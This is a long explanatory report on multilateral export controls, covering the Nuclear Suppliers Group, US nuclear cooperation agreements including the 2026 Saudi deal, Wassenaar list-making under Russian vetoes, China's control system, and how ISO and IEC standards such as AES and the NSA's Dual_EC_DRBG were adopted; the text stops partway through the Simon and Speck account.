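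Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, but did not decide to control their export until October 1978. Pakistan had working centrifuges by that year. A British trade official agreed reluctantly, because the controls were likely to harm ordinary exports. British diplomats then had to ask other governments one by one to adopt similar controls, approaching five countries known to make inverters and six more that might be able to.

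Stewart concludes that the group would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. The evidence supports this only in part. The members had discussed these goods between 1975 and 1977, when Britain already had its first information about the inverters, but had not agreed on anything. Britain also feared that the Soviet Union would use the issue to draw Pakistan closer, which gave it a reason to avoid the full group. Regular meetings might have produced a common list sooner, but the members would still have needed to trust one another with intelligence about a country they were competing to influence.

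In 1981, Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. The proposal had limited results because the committee could only interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", which excludes most general industrial goods.

### How Iraq's programme revived the group

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which had relied heavily on dual-use imports. Exporters had already begun to reconsider their rules. In 1990 a committee of the treaty's review conference had called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, and the United States and Germany had adopted the condition on their own. In March 1991 the Netherlands hosted the group's first full meeting since 1977.

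France also changed its position after the Cold War, when staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped its independence less than before and did more damage to its credibility on disarmament. By March 1991, French officials had indicated that they could accept full-scope safeguards, and France joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state in August 1992.

At a meeting in Warsaw in spring 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. They also adopted a separate list of dual-use goods, which a working group had prepared in four meetings over nine months. Members would meet at least once a year and tell one another when they refused a licence, so that a buyer turned down in one country could not simply turn to another.

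Stewart argues that the Nuclear Suppliers Group became a working regime only at this point, although most histories date it from the 1970s. The argument is strong for dual-use controls and information sharing, neither of which existed before. It is weaker for large plants, because governments kept referring to the 1975 guidelines during the years when the group did not meet.

The members still could not agree on firm rules for enrichment and reprocessing, and for almost twenty more years they promised only to "exercise restraint". In 2004 they added a catch-all rule for unlisted goods, according to a profile of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2011 they agreed that a country buying enrichment or reprocessing technology should normally have an Additional Protocol. This agreement lets IAEA inspectors visit sites where a country keeps no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow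 up signs of undeclared activity.

### The cartel charge and the exemption for India

Developing countries have accused the Nuclear Suppliers Group of being a cartel since press leaks revealed its existence in 1975. They argue that a few industrial states met in secret to restrict a technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised to share. In November 1975, the members discussed inviting customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

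British records give the charge some support. Britain's stated aims in 1975 included keeping the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state and sparing its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens. The guidelines applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. British officials chose the Zangger Committee for their 1981 proposal partly because its wider membership and basis in the treaty made it harder for developing countries to call it discriminatory.

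The suppliers answered the charge of secrecy by having the IAEA publish their guidelines in 1978. They also argued that common rules would stop exporters from winning contracts by offering weaker safeguards. Members could still compete on price and financing. After 1992, the suppliers could also argue that the group's main condition, full-scope safeguards, added no new obligation for the treaty's non-nuclear members, which had already accepted such safeguards. The condition mainly affected the few countries outside the treaty, and the treaty's members had called for it.

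The exemption for India undermined this argument. In 2005 the United States set out to resume nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. US law required full-scope safeguards for such trade, so Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to make an exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had the same requirement, and its members waived it for India by consensus in September 2008. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

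The 2008 waiver brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also gave a country with nuclear weapons access to trade that others had obtained by giving up such weapons. The suppliers could no longer say that they applied one condition to every buyer. Critics, who could already say that the rules favoured nuclear powers, could now add that the rules also favoured countries the United States wanted as partners, since Pakistan received no similar waiver.

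The waiver also weakened one part of the cartel charge, because India, the most prominent country the group had shut out, could now buy reactors and fuel from any willing member. Choi (2012) attributes the change to the strategic and economic value of the Indian market in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis at Seoul National University. The United States has so far gained little commercially. No American company had sold India a reactor by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter controls.

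### What the United States can demand on its own

A supplier can set stricter terms than the group requires. The United States does this through nuclear cooperation agreements, often called 123 agreements after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs them. A country must sign one before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. The act sets nine conditions, including permanent safeguards on everything supplied and, for non-nuclear-weapon states, safeguards on all their other nuclear activities.

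Consent rights give these agreements much of their force. A buyer needs American permission to enrich or reprocess material obtained under the agreement, or to pass it on to another country. These rights also cover material the buyer later produces with American equipment. A country that has run an American reactor for thirty years, for example, still needs permission to extract plutonium from the used fuel. The United States can demand its exports back if a non-nuclear-weapon state uses them in a nuclear explosion or breaks its safeguards agreement.

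The United States has used these rights differently with different partners. It gave Japan advance consent to reprocess used fuel. Its agreement with South Korea allowed enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission approved, but the United States opposed using that option until November 2025.

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. In its 2009 agreement, it permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing, even using its own technology. Members of Congress usually use "gold standard" to mean this promise together with an Additional Protocol, which the Emirates also accepted. The agreement lets the Emirates ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets better terms.

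### How rival sellers change the bargain

American consent rights apply only to trade under an American agreement, and American companies now sell few reactors abroad. Foreign suppliers began building 33 power reactors between 2000 and the early 2020s. Russia and China supplied 19 of them, and the United States supplied four. If a country buys a Russian reactor and Russian fuel, the United States has no say over the used fuel. A South Korean sale may leave the United States some influence, because South Korea's reactors are based on American designs.

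Saudi Arabia, for example, invited bids for its first two large reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but not from an American one. It negotiated with the United States for more than a decade while refusing to give up enrichment or accept an Additional Protocol. The United States dropped both demands, and the two governments signed an agreement in July 2026.

Under their nuclear cooperation agreement, the United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying whether enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment up to 5 percent uranium-235, and up to 20 percent after another study. The United States, which has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement, would not share centrifuge designs. One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and operate.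 *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) questions how they would keep information from leaking or protect the plant in a war. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

A separate safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol and would let IAEA inspectors visit sites involved in US–Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving them no new right to visit suspicious sites elsewhere. That limit matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

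Supporters of the deal say that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with weaker safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has done so, although both cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and are subject to its 2011 rule on enrichment. Russia also has a commercial reason not to offer enrichment, because it likes to sell fuel for the life of its reactors. Competition for reactor sales explains why Saudi Arabia could wait, but it does not show that a rival was ready to offer enrichment.

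The 2011 rule applies to the United States too. It allows sales to a country without an Additional Protocol if, for the time being, the country has "appropriate safeguards agreements" approved by the IAEA's board. Washington might argue that its arrangement with Saudi Arabia qualifies, but its unclassified assessment of the deal does not address the question.

Fewer sellers would not necessarily mean stricter terms. Choi compared three sets of exports from the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed hard for India and relaxed their safeguards. They competed less in South Korea, where the United States persuaded Canada to agree on strict conditions and pressed France not to sell reprocessing technology. The Soviet Union had no rival in North Korea, yet it paid little attention to the risk of proliferation. Choi concludes that moderate competition works best, because suppliers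 then have a reason to watch one another. But the comparison covers only three cases, and the buyers differed in other ways. India was a large and attractive market and North Korea was neither, so the sellers' behaviour may have depended on the customer as much as on the competition.

The day after announcing the Saudi agreement, Donald Trump said it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) projected that the thirty-year agreement would come into force in December 2026, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could make it harder to carry out. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the agreement (Al-Monitor, *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear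 deal*, 2026). Once it is in force, the Emirates could invoke the clause in their own agreement and ask for the right to enrich uranium.

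## Who decides what goes on the control lists, and what happens when a member blocks them?

Exporting states set the common control lists by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. Russia has done this repeatedly since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States, the EU and several partners responded by controlling the blocked items under their own laws. China, which has no vote on the main list of industrial goods, has built a separate control system.

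### From proposal to licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps the main list of industrial dual-use goods and updates it every year. A member proposes a change, and government specialists in the Experts Group negotiate the technical wording. The plenary, a meeting of all 42 members, usually makes the final decision in December, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. As with the other informal groups, a new entry binds companies only after their own government writes it into law.

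A recent change to the entry on ceramic composites took almost a year to reach European exporters. These materials stay strong at very high temperatures, which makes them useful in civilian and military engines. The members agreed on the change in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records that EU governments scheduled talks for January and April 2026 on a draft of their own list.

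On 14 September the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the updated EU list. The additions included composites reinforced with mullite, a heat-resistant mineral, apparently because of the decision in Vienna. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine the update, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters. A German manufacturer that wants to sell such a composite to Brazil must now apply for a licence from the German authorities, who decide whether to grant it.

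Governments can still authorise exports of listed items. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3 percent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

### Why expertise and industry matter

Much of the negotiation is about numerical thresholds. The EU entry for quantum computers, for example, starts at 34 qubits, the machines' basic units of information, and also sets a maximum error rate. A lower qubit threshold would cover small research machines, while a higher one would allow more capable machines to be exported without a licence. Under Wassenaar's published criteria, members should also consider whether the item is available from countries outside the group and whether it can be defined clearly and objectively.

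A state with a large industry is better placed to answer these questions. Its officials can ask companies how well a machine performs, who buys it and which foreign rivals make something similar, and they can ask their armed forces what it is good for. A government without such companies or laboratories has to rely on what other members tell it.

States also use this knowledge to remove old entries. In 2025 the members dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant.

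Producing states also matter because a control achieves little if they do not apply it. A rule on the most advanced chipmaking machines would be nearly useless without the Netherlands, home of the manufacturer ASML. The Netherlands also chairs the Experts Group, although the post gives it no extra vote. Expertise helps a state draft an entry that others will accept, but a state can block an entry without any, and Malta has as much formal power to do so as the United States.

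### COCOM's veto and Wassenaar's

The Wassenaar Arrangement's predecessor was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a Cold War body that France did not want nuclear exporters to imitate. Any of COCOM's 17 members, most of them in NATO, could veto another member's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

COCOM ended in 1994, and Wassenaar began work two years later with Russia among its founding members. Wassenaar does not target a particular region or group of states, and its members cannot veto one another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association. Members exchange information about some of their exports, but one may approve a sale that another has refused. They must still maintain national control systems as rigorous as those of the former COCOM countries, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

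Under Wassenaar, a member can keep an item off the common list but cannot interfere with another member's licences. Both rules became important after 2022. The Soviet Union, COCOM's main target, had not been a member of COCOM, but Russia belonged to Wassenaar and could block controls meant partly to keep technology from its own armed forces. It could not stop Germany or Japan from controlling the same technology on their own.

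### Why the 2013 spyware rule needed rewriting

Members can all agree to a rule that is badly drafted. In 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or change how other software runs. They wanted to make it harder for companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to sell surveillance tools, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

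The wording also affected people who defend computers. A researcher who discovers a security flaw may write a short program that exploits it, to prove to the software's maker that the flaw is real. That program does much the same thing as spyware, and the new entry also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such programs. Sending the details to a company abroad could therefore require a licence, which can take weeks to get. Criminals may find the same flaw in that time.

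When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the control in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department withdrew it. The United States then asked the other members to renegotiate. Inside Cybersecurity's *Industry details alternative to stripping cyber export controls from Wassenaar agreement* reports that one industry coalition wanted the whole provision removed or, failing that, an exclusion for hardware and an explicit statement of what the provision did not cover.

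In 2017 the members exempted disclosing security flaws and responding to cyber incidents. SecurityWeek still considered the wording too broad. The United States adopted the control in 2021, years after the EU, so US and EU exporters had worked under different rules despite the common list.

The control was hard to draft partly because Wassenaar usually defines items by technical measurements, such as the power or wavelength that separates an ordinary laser from a militarily useful one. No such measurement separates spyware from a security-testing tool, because they differ mainly in who uses them and with whose permission. The episode also shows the influence of a large industry, since American companies persuaded their government to reopen a text that 41 states had already agreed to.

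### How governments got around Russia's veto

Russia has used its membership of Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group to veto new list entries, according to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

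Russia is responsible for only part of the delay. Wassenaar's plenary did not meet between 2019 and late 2022 because of COVID-19, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Stewart (2023) says in *Export Controls in an Era of Strategic Competition* that the main regimes largely stagnated during the pandemic. Even without a veto, members can take a long time to agree on a new entry. Russia has also not blocked every change, and in 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes.

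The most important blocked proposals concerned newer technologies, including quantum computers and equipment for making chips. Governments that supported these proposals began to adopt them as plurilateral controls, which some states adopt together without the consent of every member of a regime. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden created national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

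In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and other items, along with a licence exception that gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls. The exception, called Implemented Export Controls, lets American companies send a listed item to certain countries without an individual licence, provided the US government considers their controls on the item equivalent to its own. A government that adopts the control thus makes it easier for its companies and laboratories to buy from the United States. Verdier describes a similar exchange in the nuclear case, where states gained access to technology in return for accepting rules, but the US arrangement requires no treaty and gives Russia no vote.

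National lists worked less well inside the EU. They differed in wording, legal form and coverage, and most goods move freely between EU countries, so a buyer could look for a member state that did not control the item. EU law partly remedies this by letting one member state require a licence for an item on another's national list, though each government can choose whether to use this power. To help them use it, the Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

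### The EU's legal route

In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding the blocked items to the EU's common list. It identified Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation as a possible legal route, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. Article 17 lets the Commission amend the list to match commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes. This route was difficult because Wassenaar had not adopted the items.

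EU governments solved this by making the commitment themselves. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as sufficient. That was a generous reading of the article, since commitments by some Wassenaar members are not a decision by the whole group, and one EU state, Cyprus, is not a member.

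The resulting law, Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, took effect on 15 November 2025. It covers quantum computers and the cooling systems they need, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips, 3D printers and peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids. These were the first items on the EU list that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on.

In 4A506, the EU's control code for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. The next digit normally identifies the source of the control, from 0 for Wassenaar to 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Commission used 5, the next free digit, for the new entries, so officials and exporters call them the "500 series".

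The Commission used this route again in 2026. Besides the changes that the regimes had agreed on, the list that took effect in November added equipment for cleaning single wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and for inspecting the masks used to print the finest circuits. It also extended the controls on advanced computing chips. Britain planned similar updates for early December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

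A common EU list also makes it harder for a foreign government to press one member state at a time. The Netherlands had restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure, and Holland High Tech (2025), a Dutch industry organisation, says one aim of the change was to protect against such pressure. If so, greater independence from the United States was one reason the EU adopted controls that Washington wanted.

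### Speed and legitimacy

The EU's route is faster than waiting for Russia. The new law came less than six months after the governments' commitment, whereas Wassenaar had been deadlocked for about three years. The EU could move quickly partly because experts had already discussed quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and 3D printing at Wassenaar. If members stopped taking new proposals there, later EU updates might take longer to prepare.

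The main argument against acting in smaller groups is that fewer states will regard the result as a common rule. India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement but not in the EU. India and Mexico once suspected the export control regimes of blocking transfers of advanced technology, and membership gave them a say. A rule made by the EU and its closest partners may revive that suspicion. Bromley and Maletta also warn that controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt how members evaluate technology and share information.

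These objections apply less to the 500 series than to some other recent controls. The EU requires a licence for listed items whatever the destination, and its member states had supported the same controls at Wassenaar. The Trump administration, by contrast, has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, according to SIPRI. A control is hard to defend as a security measure if the government will relax it in return for a trade concession.

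In March 2025, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed" staff contact with foreign governments. This could weaken the arrangement in a different way from Russia's vetoes, by depriving other members of much of the technical knowledge needed to write good control-list entries.

China-US Focus reports that Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for a modern successor to COCOM, and Stewart proposed a new multilateral regime to review trade. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* recommends closer coordination among like-minded suppliers and more outreach to countries outside the regimes. Bromley and Maletta note that proposals for alternatives have gained little support, and take this as a sign that the existing regimes are still useful. The lack of support may also mean that governments find it good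 enough to match one another's national controls.

The gain in speed seems to outweigh the drawbacks for technologies that would otherwise have no common control at all. The loss of legitimacy is harder to judge because the first entries are only a year old. Some countries outside the regimes use the EU list as a model, and much will depend on whether they copy the 500 series too. If they do, the series could become an international norm without Wassenaar's approval.

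### China's export control system

China has moved from following other states' lists to writing many rules of its own. Western governments regarded it as a source of proliferation until the early 2000s. It then improved its controls, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and Wassenaar. Those applications stalled because members still doubted its record, and China gradually lost interest.

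China's current system is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and the 2024 regulations on dual-use items. The Ministry of Commerce grants most licences. According to Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su of SIPRI, the reforms brought China's lists closer to those of Wassenaar and the other regimes. The reforms also gave China tools that resemble American ones, as the table shows.

| Chinese tool | What it does | American counterpart |
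|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Can restrict or prohibit a foreign company's trade with China | Entity List |
| Watch list | Makes trade harder for buyers who do not cooperate with Chinese checks on how they use a product | Unverified List |
| Rules on re-export | Apply to foreigners who pass on Chinese dual-use items or products containing them | US controls on re-exports |

Only the United States had previously applied its export controls to foreign companies in this way, and China had strongly criticised it for doing so. China also forbids its companies to cooperate with foreign governments' inspections without the ministry's approval, according to the University of Cologne's *China's export control of dual-use items* (2026). This can put Chinese buyers of American equipment in a difficult position, because the United States may insist on checking how they use it.

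Researchers mostly explain China's export control system as a response to American policy. A report from China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, traces how export controls changed from a Cold War measure against communist states, including China, into a means of preventing proliferation and then into an economic weapon. It describes China gradually building its own framework as it came to believe that others were exploiting its dependence on them. Gong (2026), in *From "Apprentice" to Practitioner*, concludes that the system has matured.

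### Rare earths and the 2026 measures

China's strongest position is in critical minerals, including rare earths, which are metals needed for powerful magnets and many electronic products. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing number of these materials and for the technology to process them. The multilateral regimes control some of the same materials, but only in forms that meet technical specifications such as a minimum purity. China's controls go well beyond those specifications and cover some materials that other governments do not usually consider dual-use.

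Most of the Chinese rules require a licence and do not name a target country, with important exceptions. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States. In October 2025, at the height of a trade dispute, it extended controls on certain critical materials beyond its borders. After Trump and Xi Jinping reached an agreement, China suspended that measure for a year.

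Licences can cause trouble even for countries China is not trying to punish. European importers complained in a 2025 survey of long delays and unclear procedures. Companies also objected to how much information the ministry requested, including photographs of their production lines. The applications have shown China in much more detail which foreign companies depend on its products, and therefore where future restrictions would hurt most.

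China used the system several times in 2026. In January it banned exports of dual-use items to military users in Japan, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. It also placed 20 Japanese companies on its control list, which bars exports of dual-use items to them, and another 20 on its watch list. In April it added seven European entities to the control list over arms sales to Taiwan. The announcement came one day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia.

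The July additions were more openly retaliatory. China listed 14 European entities, including the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, and a ministry spokesperson said this was a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the measure bars both Chinese exporters and foreigners from supplying the 14 with dual-use items of Chinese origin. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that in October the ministry announced that exporters of 40 more products in AI, biotechnology and solar power would have to register before shipping them.

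The Chinese government justifies its controls in much the same terms as other governments do. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Export Controls* (2021) calls export controls standard international practice. The commerce ministry said the measures against Japan were meant to curb its "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. Some governments reply that China has not adequately explained its rules, or that they are broader than security requires. The equal numbers in July support the second criticism, since a list based only on military risk would be unlikely to match the EU's sanctions so exactly.

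At the United Nations, China has sided with countries that complain about export controls. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolutions proposed by China that criticised "undue restrictions" on peaceful trade in technology. Maletta and Su note that this appears to contradict China's own conduct, although Chinese officials see no contradiction. The 2024 resolution was milder than the earlier ones, and a Chinese white paper in late 2025 emphasised the country's active role in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

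China's influence so far is closer to what Fang and Zhang call authority than to leadership. Foreign companies obey China's rules because they need its materials, but China has less to offer governments that might adopt the rules voluntarily. Its influence also gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers, though it may last longer in technologies that China develops first. The Swedish National China Centre's *Technology as leverage* (2026) describes possible Chinese restrictions on such technologies as a greater long-term risk to Europe than the current ones, and reports that China's new Five-Year Plan calls for a stronger export control system.

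Bromley and Maletta suggest that the regimes review China's old applications to join, in the hope that membership would bring its controls back towards the common lists. Membership would also let China block new entries to those lists, as Russia does. Every current Wassenaar member, including Japan and the United States, would have to consent to China's admission.

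## How do technical standards carry one country's rules to others?

A country's rules can spread abroad through technical standards if its experts write a specification that foreign companies adopt. The main international standards bodies decide by vote, so no single member can block a text, as Russia can at the Wassenaar Arrangement, and even a leading state cannot impose one. The United States sponsored an encryption method that now protects bank transactions worldwide, but later failed to win approval for two others, partly because foreign experts distrusted the agency that had designed them.

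### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Two non-governmental organisations in Geneva account for 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods, according to the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic equipment, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers almost everything else. They share a committee on information technology.

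Each organisation accepts one member per country, and each member has one vote on the final draft, according to AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States, for example, and DIN represents Germany. These national bodies choose which committees to join and send experts to the meetings, who often work for companies, universities or government agencies.

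A new standard begins with a proposal, which the committee may study for several months before it agrees to start work. Experts in a working group then write a draft and revise it until they think it is ready. Next, the committee's national bodies usually comment and vote on it. Finally, ISO sends the draft to all its members, who have 12 weeks to respond, according to Standards Norway. According to ISO, the draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Abstentions do not count under ISO's directives.

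Suppose 24 participating members vote on a draft. Sixteen approve, which is exactly two-thirds, and eight object. Another 36 countries also vote, and eight of them object. The draft has the committee's support but fails because 16 of the 60 votes are negative and the limit is 15.

Committees try to settle objections before a vote. They aim for consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. Many national bodies lack the specialists to judge every draft, so they abstain on the rest or approve them by default. A few well-prepared delegations can therefore have a lot of influence.

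### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) describes several ways a voluntary standard can come to bind companies. The simplest is for a government to refer to the standard in its law, where a single line can make a long technical document legally binding. Governments that lack the time or expertise to write technical rules often do this.

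A government can also attach conditions to its spending. If it funds only laboratories that buy from compliant suppliers, suppliers who want that business have to comply, even though no law covers them directly. This works best where publicly funded purchases make up a large part of demand.

A large economy can extend its rules far beyond its borders by refusing products from sellers that ignore them. Berman gives the example of the EU's data protection law, which changed how companies handle personal data worldwide. A small country has less influence because a supplier may give up its market rather than comply.

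Courts and insurers can also push companies to follow a standard. After an accident, a court may ask whether a company took reasonable care, and the judge can compare its conduct with a recognised standard. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover if a company does not follow the standard. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because the damages could far exceed everything the company owns.

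Trade law gives governments another reason to choose international standards over their own. As Büthe and Mattli note, the World Trade Organization's treaty favours standards from bodies such as ISO. A government that bases its product rules on an ISO standard is therefore harder to accuse of protecting its own industry.

### Büthe and Mattli on who gets their way

Büthe and Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* that a country's influence over international standards depends less on its economic power than on how well its own standards organisations fit the international process. Its companies need to hear about a proposal while experts are still drafting it. They also need to agree on one position, because a divided delegation is easy to ignore.

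European companies have an advantage in setting product standards because national bodies pass information down to them and combine their views, and regional organisations coordinate the national bodies. The book chapter *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology* calls these features domestic coordination and institutional hierarchy. American product standards come from many competing private organisations, so an American company may learn of a proposal late or find that its country has no agreed view.

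To test this, the two scholars studied ISO, the IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the financial reporting rules that companies in more than a hundred countries use. These bodies keep few records, so the scholars had to ask companies directly, and they surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and industries. They also conducted over 200 interviews. European interests tended to prevail in product standards and American interests in financial standards, where the American system is more centralised.

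The comparison is useful because the United States is equally rich and powerful in both fields, so its economic weight cannot explain the difference, but voting rules might. AICGS reports that American companies and standards bodies complain that European countries vote as a bloc in ISO and the IEC, where the United States has only one vote. The accounting board has no national votes, so bloc voting would also explain why Europe succeeds in products and not in finance. Both explanations may be partly right, since early drafting determines what members vote on and friendly votes help it pass. The survey also measures influence mainly through companies' accounts of their own experience.

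Büthe and Mattli found that states play little part in this process. Encryption is different, because governments use it to protect their secrets and intelligence agencies want to break it.

### How an American competition produced a world standard

In 1997 the US government wanted to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it had adopted twenty years earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was responsible for the replacement but could not order companies to use it. Many cryptographers suspected NIST of being too close to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. In 1993 the government had promoted an encryption system that used a secret algorithm and gave law enforcement a way to recover users' keys. Exporters needed a special licence to sell full-strength DES abroad, so foreign customers often received weaker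 versions.

NIST responded by holding an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The winning method had to be public and free of royalties worldwide, according to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*. It also had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. DES keys had only 56 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that could try every DES key in one day would need about 13 billion billion years (2⁷² days) to try every 128-bit key.

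Cryptographers from twelve countries submitted fifteen candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard. NIST published them, invited anyone to attack them and held conferences where the designers answered questions. Outside researchers found successful attacks on five of the fifteen. NIST then chose five finalists, and in October 2000 it selected Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Smid (2021), who was the NIST official in charge, describes the work in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* as a cooperative effort by government, industry and academics.

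The US government approved the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) for its own use in November 2001, and companies around the world adopted it voluntarily. It now protects classified data, online shopping and social media apps, according to NIST. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017*, put the benefit to the US economy at about $250 billion. The estimate deserves some caution, because NIST commissioned the study and it relies on a survey of companies and agencies that use or build encryption systems. The study's estimates of the return per dollar range from $29 to $1,976, depending on whose benefits it counts.

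The adoption of AES is better evidence of American influence than the dollar figure. NIST could not force anyone to use AES, so it had to make the standard easy to trust. Choosing a foreign design probably helped, since it was hard to argue that the NSA had secretly written it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the loss of trust

The NSA later promoted its own random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption needs random numbers because an attacker who can predict a computer's keys does not have to break the encryption itself.

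The generator performs calculations with two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. These points are related by a number *d*:

P = *d* × Q

Someone who knows *d* can take a small amount of the generator's output, work out its internal state and predict the numbers that follow. Calculating *d* from P and Q is not feasible. But the points in the standard came from the NSA, and whoever chooses the points can pick *d* first and keep it secret.

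NSA representatives told ISO's experts that the random number generators in their draft were not secure enough and lobbied them to include Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA described this effort as "a challenge in finesse", according to Ashur and Luykx in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. Some experts objected that Dual_EC_DRBG was slow and worked in an unusual way, but ISO adopted it in November 2005. Ashur and Luykx point out that this was before NIST adopted it.

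The security company RSA made the generator the default in one of its products, reportedly after the NSA paid it $10 million. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the agency's campaign. Two years later, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that an attacker had changed Q in its products. The change could have let the attacker read customers' communications by exploiting a weakness that the NSA had presumably wanted for itself.

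### Why ISO's experts turned down Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013, the year of the Snowden leaks. They use little computing power, so they suit small devices such as sensors. The United States proposed them in 2014 for a joint ISO and IEC standard on lightweight encryption. The NSA said it wanted the Defense Department to be able to buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

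Only four countries answered the first consultation. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway opposed them. The committee then appointed two of the NSA designers as editors of the project, which put them in charge of the draft and the replies to comments.

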